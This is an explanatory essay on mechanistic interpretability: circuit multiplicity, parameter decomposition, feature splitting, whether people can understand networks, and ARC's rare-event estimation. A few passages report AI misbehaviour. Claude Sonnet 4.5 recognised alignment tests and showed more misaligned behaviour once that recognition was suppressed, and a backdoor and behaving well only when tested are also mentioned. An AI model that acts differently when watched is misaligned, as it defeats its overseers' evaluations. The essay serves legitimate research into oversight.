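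The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched the network in two ways.

- *Circuit first.* They deleted every possible selection of neurons and connections and checked whether the rest still computed XOR perfectly. In 85 cases it did. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations.
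- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could play the part of each gate. The test was to replace a group's activations with those from another input and see whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, and most of them contradict each other.

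The number of interpretations per circuit is less worrying than it looks, because the way we label neurons can create the ambiguity. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Both labels fit the activations, but we only have to choose between them if we insist on a yes-or-no label instead of describing the neuron as an adder.

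The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

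However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, though the effect was no longer statistically significant beyond four. A language model uses its weights for many tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than a network with a single task, but nobody has shown that the effect continues at that scale.

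### Different circuits or different parts?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to two neurons, A and B. Both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since they are the same size.

Intervening on single neurons helps distinguish the circuits. If the input is 1 and A is forced to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the full network's behavior under such interventions.

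If a network can lose either of two parts as long as it keeps the other, the adversarial test used in parameter decomposition would not settle which one is important. Two accounts of the network can include the same two parts and differ only in which one is marked as necessary. Many valid circuits are therefore compatible with a single correct list of parts.

Experiments on language models partly fit this picture. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each combination of model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

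Circuits from different bands contained different connections, but connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. The differences therefore don't show that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

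The tests can detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. However, the units in the Pythia study were whole attention heads and MLPs, so the procedure would not have detected differences inside a head.

Other results give less support to the idea of one correct division. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

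*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that different selections of parts can produce the same answer. If three parts add 4, 3 and 1 to a logit, the first adds as much as the other two together. A large model has so many possible selections of parts that many of them will produce nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals don't change the top answer when its logit is well above the others.

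All these studies select from a fixed list of parts, such as heads or neurons, whereas parameter decomposition has to find the list.

### Feature splitting

A list of parts is unlikely to be the correct one if its length depends on how many parts the researcher allowed for. Dictionaries of features often have this defect because of feature splitting. A transcoder with one feature for numbers might have separate features for dates, prices and page numbers if it were given a larger dictionary, even though the network has not changed.

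Parameter components should resist splitting, as the example of the identity matrix showed. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model four times, allowing between about 19,000 and 156,000 subcomponents, which is half to four times as many as in their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens. The earlier figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition used a threshold based on average causal importance instead. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant, so the larger decompositions did not improve one by worsening the other.

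Transcoders behaved very differently. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to about 32,000, nearly all the new features came into use.

The larger transcoder's extra features could be new, or they could come from splitting features in the smaller one. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the vectors that the units write, and counted two units as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the features in the smaller transcoder, 57.0 per cent had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests splitting. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

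The 2.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the similarity between VPD runs was low in general and a subcomponent with no match can't have two matches. The steady count is more convincing, and Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks with known mechanisms. But a steady count shows only that the runs found a similar number of parts, not that they found the same ones.

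### Agreement between random starts

If a network has one correct division into parts, a good method should find it whatever random seed it starts with. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on the same model with different random seeds. For each unit in one run, they found the most similar unit in the other, then averaged these best similarities. A score of 1 would mean every unit had an exact counterpart. They did the same for transcoders.

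| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, input vectors V | 0.52 |
| VPD, output vectors U | 0.48 |
| VPD, input or output vectors before training | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents UVᵀ | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| VPD, full components after grouping | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
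| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

VPD's scores are far above chance but far too low to show that two runs find the same parts. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Whole subcomponents score lower still. Each is an outer product of two vectors, so the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their vectors. If both pairs of vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the subcomponents have a similarity of 0.25.

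Transcoders with the usual training agree with each other much better. The closer comparison is with transcoders trained on final predictions, as VPD is, and VPD does about as well as those or slightly better. The usual training requires a transcoder to reproduce every activation, which is a more tightly specified task. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of what it reproduces is interference that doesn't affect the output.

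Agreement also doesn't prove that a division is correct. The singular value decomposition gives essentially the same answer every time, except when singular values are tied, but it can still mix unrelated features. The transcoders with the highest agreement are the same type as those that split features when given a larger dictionary.

Two runs can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the true component is a two-dimensional identity matrix. One run might split it along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along the two diagonals. Each pair of pieces adds up exactly to the identity, and the network needs both pieces in either case. But the highest similarity between the two runs' vectors is 0.71, and between their subcomponents only 0.5. Grouping the pieces should remove this kind of disagreement, because both pairs have the same sum.

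In VPD, grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, so arbitrary splits inside larger components do not seem to explain most of the disagreement. However, the grouping method has known limitations, which could also explain the small increase.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. Neural networks may learn so well partly because their parameter space contains many good solutions. The researchers suggest that a network could likewise have many equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, rather than one set of true mechanisms.

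### Do mechanisms add up to the weights?

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum with one term for each mechanism. Olah and colleagues made the same assumption in their work on weight superposition but later came to doubt it. In their counterexample, a network has to double each of two features. With enough room, it would use two weights, both equal to 2.

Now suppose the two features have to share one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, so that at strength 3 the first feature is 3 and the second is −3. A single weight of 2 can then double both features, giving 6 and −6, and later neurons can separate positive from negative values. If the weight were the sum of the two mechanisms, it would have to be 2 + 2 = 4. Olah and colleagues suggest that weights in such cases may behave more like a maximum than a sum, leaving aside complications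 with signs.

The natural interpretation is that the weight is one mechanism, which doubles whatever the dimension contains. A parameter decomposition would presumably find this single mechanism, which is reasonable because nothing in the weight distinguishes the two features. We could instead split the weight into 1 + 1, with one half for each feature, but each half would only pass its feature on unchanged, and the network would need both halves every time.

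Olah and colleagues accept that this answer is tempting when the weight is perfectly shared. They think it is less natural when features lie at other angles, because the mechanisms then only partly share their weights and have different values. For example, in their network that passes 128 features through 16 dimensions, a single component would hide real differences between the connections, while separate components might not add up to the weights.

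Defenders of the additive view reply that in the known constructions for packing many circuits into one network, the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights. Circuits interfere because one circuit's weights act on activations meant for another, but each circuit still has its own parameter vector. These constructions show that a network can combine mechanisms by addition. However, people designed them, and training may produce arrangements that the designers did not consider.

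A second hard case shows that addition, even when it holds, is not enough to determine the division. Bushnaq and colleagues take it from a forum post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes how to fit many circuits into a narrow network if only one is active at a time. The neurons are grouped into blocks, and each circuit passes its signal back and forth between two of them while large negative biases silence the others. Because each pair of blocks can have its own weights, the number of circuits grows with the square of the number of blocks. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits fit into layers with 21 neurons.

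In simplified form, we can picture the weights that carry the signal as a grid with eight columns for the starting blocks, eight rows for the destinations and one number for each circuit. There are at least three ways to divide the grid:

| Division | Parts | Parts needed on each input |
|---|---|---|
| One part for each circuit | 64 | 1 |
| One part for each column | 8 | 1 |
| One part for each row | 8 | 1 |

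The parts in every division add up to the same weights. Each part has rank one, because a matrix with only one nonzero column or row is an outer product. Removing unneeded parts does no harm, since they read from inactive blocks or write to suppressed ones. A method that only minimised the number of parts in use would not favour the 64 circuits over the eight columns.

VPD's penalty on frequent use breaks the tie in favour of the 64 separate circuits. If each circuit acts once in a batch of 64 inputs, the penalty before averaging is 64·log₂2 = 64 for separate circuits and 64·log₂9 ≈ 203 for columns or rows, each of which matters eight times. A practical reason to agree with this choice is that someone can delete one circuit without losing seven others. But the choice of penalty was largely pragmatic, so the "correct" division here depends on how researchers measure simplicity as well as on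 the network.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for a correct division would be stronger if runs with different random starts, and preferably methods with different training objectives, found the same full components. This agreement should hold when capacity changes. The evidence would be stronger still if the components also predicted the effects of edits not used to find them, as in the small-scale exchange of "np" and "pd". Researchers could also plant known circuits in a larger network and check whether the method recovers them among everything else the network has learned.

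The clearest evidence against a single correct division would be two decompositions of the same network that pass every test and are equally simple, but divide the weights in ways that can't be reconciled by regrouping the parts. The low agreement between VPD runs is not yet such evidence, because the main decomposition did badly against strong adversaries, and two flawed decompositions can differ even if the network has only one correct division.

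One could compare two runs directly by removing a component found in the first and using the second to predict on which inputs the output will change. If the predictions kept failing, at least one decomposition would be wrong about the network. If they succeeded in both directions, the runs might be two descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and edit a model could use either description, but an auditor who wants to know how many separate mechanisms the model has for some task could get two different answers.

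## Whether people could understand a complete account

Even a correct list of a network's parts might be too long for anyone to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues found nearly 10,000 subcomponents in a small language model, and Turner and colleagues needed millions of virtual weights to preserve most of the performance of an even smaller one. Leading models are thousands of times larger. Researchers disagree about whether a person could understand a complete account of such a model, and whether anyone needs to.

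### The compressibility argument

The sceptical case comes from Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They reason roughly as follows:

1. A network that matches people on a broad range of tasks has to store a vast amount of detail about the world.
2. Nobody can compress that detail into a description short enough to keep in mind.
3. People need such a description to understand something.
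4. People can therefore understand only the recipe for the network, meaning its architecture, training objective and learning rule.

The recipe for an image classifier takes less than 100 lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short set of rules is known for playing Go well, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely games of Go at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A rule that excludes half of them leaves 5·10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take more than 5,000 such rules to narrow them to a single game.

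The first premise is hard to dispute for language models. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 object categories and more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

A large network can have less to explain than its size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated linear network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions because its connection matrix has a low rank. Training can also simplify a network. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), grokking typically comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, as a general method replaces memorised examples. This can shorten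 the explanation of a skill that follows a rule, such as modular addition, but not of a list of facts that follow no rule.

The second premise is probably true of the facts, but a long description can still be easy to understand. Nobody can summarise a telephone directory in a page, yet anyone can look up an entry and understand it. If a language model stored each fact as a separate entry, a complete account of its knowledge would be tedious but readable. An account of how to play Go would be harder to understand, because the value of a move depends on the whole board. Merullo and colleagues damaged a model's recall of facts much more than its logical reasoning, which suggests that the two depend on partly different directions in the weights, but doesn't show that each fact is stored separately.

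Lillicrap and Kording also require that a useful description let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training one. Cammarata and colleagues did something like this for curve detectors, but nobody has done it for a whole image classifier. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. They allow that someone may find a better language for describing trained networks, or prove that none exists.

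Understanding a network's training code is more useful to people who build networks than to people who inspect them. An engineer can change the code and train a new network. But the same code can produce a model with or without a backdoor, depending on the training text, so an auditor who understands only the code cannot tell which one they have.

### Understanding a network part by part

The third premise seems the weakest. No programmer can keep a whole operating system in mind, but programmers still understand operating systems. A programmer fixing the printing code reads that code and relies on the rest of the system to behave as documented. Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program suggests that people could understand a network in the same way. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treats superposition as the first problem to solve and sets out how researchers might then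 deal with scale.

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares studying a model's behaviour from outside to debugging with print statements, which give a few bits of information at a time and can mislead. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects that understanding why a safety method works will remain useful when models change.

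He proposes starting with a small model, an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Patterns that recur in it could make GPT-2 easier to interpret, and so on. As evidence of progress, he compares the sizes of circuits. The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for predicting which of two people a sentence will name next has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. In weight-sparse models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

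This comparison favours the newer work because, as Gao acknowledges, OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable, whereas the older circuit came from an ordinary model. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

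A commenter on Gao's post argues that looking up one part at a time does not avoid the problem of detail, because to be sure of the answer to a single question, a person also has to know that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Programming languages provide some of this assurance through rules that can prevent one piece of code from altering another's variables. Transformers have no such rule, because all their layers share one residual stream.

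The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the ablated part look less important than it was.

Some methods for interpreting parameters try to ensure that a network can be understood one part at a time. Weight sparsity limits which parts can interact, and VPD trains its decompositions against an adversary. But weight-sparse models need a great deal of compute, and the VPD decomposition did badly against a strong adversary. Reading part by part can work for networks whose parts interact in limited and known ways, but nobody has shown that the parts of large dense models do.

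### Partial tools or complete reverse engineering

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 his team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons:

- Networks hold features in superposition, including across layers.
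- Learned dictionaries of features leave large errors, which show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablations hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on far more than one pass through the network.
- Inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace leading ones.

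The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt a model's activations, but later concluded that it had learned little from these scores about what the autoencoders were good for.

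One example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, without any account of the weights. The subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of the tests, so its true rate of misaligned behaviour could be different.

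Nanda's aims had already become more modest by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his summary, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. The DeepMind team regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. The team does not claim that this work is useless or should stop.

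In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could summarise the model's behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

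Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale down research into a model's individual parts and study higher-level patterns instead, much as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. They cite the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.

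The argument about terabytes is a convincing objection to a one-paragraph summary, but Gao isn't proposing one. A complete account could be as long as the documentation of a large program, with each reader consulting only a few pages. Unusual cases are a problem for every simplified account, including a high-level one. Lillicrap and Kording discuss a similar comparison with gases, which temperature and pressure describe well because the atoms are interchangeable. Each neuron may be different, however, and they doubt that any compact description could work for tasks that depend on a lot of detail.

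The field's record is stronger evidence against the ambitious approach. Since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, researchers have published circuits in weight-sparse models and the first full VPD decomposition of a language model, but these cover only small networks. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for high-level methods, because the researchers needed only one direction in the activations.

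One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that requiring people to show a use in advance steers them away from fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability methods compete on task performance with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals. As a result, the methods that survive are those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

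Nanda's team has a partial answer, since it accepts testing any falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. Someone who claims to understand a set of weights can predict what an edit to them will do, and researchers can test that prediction. This doesn't settle how long researchers should pursue an approach that hasn't yet produced useful predictions. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, while Gao defends ambitious research that may fail.

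### Explanations that people cannot read

ARC, which created AlgZoo, drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects most networks to contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes describing these structures in a formal language for an algorithm to use. The description could be as long as the network and just as unreadable.

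The algorithm would use the weights and the explanation to estimate the network's average output over some range of inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. An algorithm that used the independence of the failures could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

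ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly as long as the network or shorter, that would let an algorithm pass the test ARC used for AlgZoo. To pass, the algorithm must do at least as well as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. An explanation could meet this standard by stating the answer if there were only one question, so ARC requires accurate estimates across a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

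The estimate must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, a network might have 1,024 possible inputs and a known structure that suggests an average output of 0. If 100 tested inputs all give 1, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until the explanation includes a reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well. This matters if a model might behave well when tested and badly otherwise.

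People could check such an algorithm's estimates against what the network does for common events, but not for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. ARC does not require the algorithm to verify the explanation, and hopes instead for a guarantee about the procedure that produces explanations during training. People would then have to trust the mathematics of the procedure, which they could read, rather than the explanation.

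The clearest result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate layer by layer how the weights change its mean, variances, correlations and finer statistics. For a single ReLU whose input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

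In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. A sample of that size would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing one such event.

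But random weights contain nothing a network has learned. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their methods have good guarantees only for random networks. A trained network would need an explanation of its structure, and ARC failed to find an adequate one for a network with just 432 parameters.

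*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator. The researcher would regard continued failure to find simple examples as "a huge red flag". Handling real text is also an unsolved problem, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a language model.

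The overview also gives a reason the parameters alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that, in practice, studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no efficient method could recover the original structure. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Ordinary training may never obscure structure this thoroughly, but someone who reads only the finished weights cannot rule it out in the worst case.

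In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026, says that even the behaviour of leading models very likely has an explanation in principle. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that finding one is not much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary, but thinks its approach is significantly more likely to succeed than ambitious mechanistic interpretability. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
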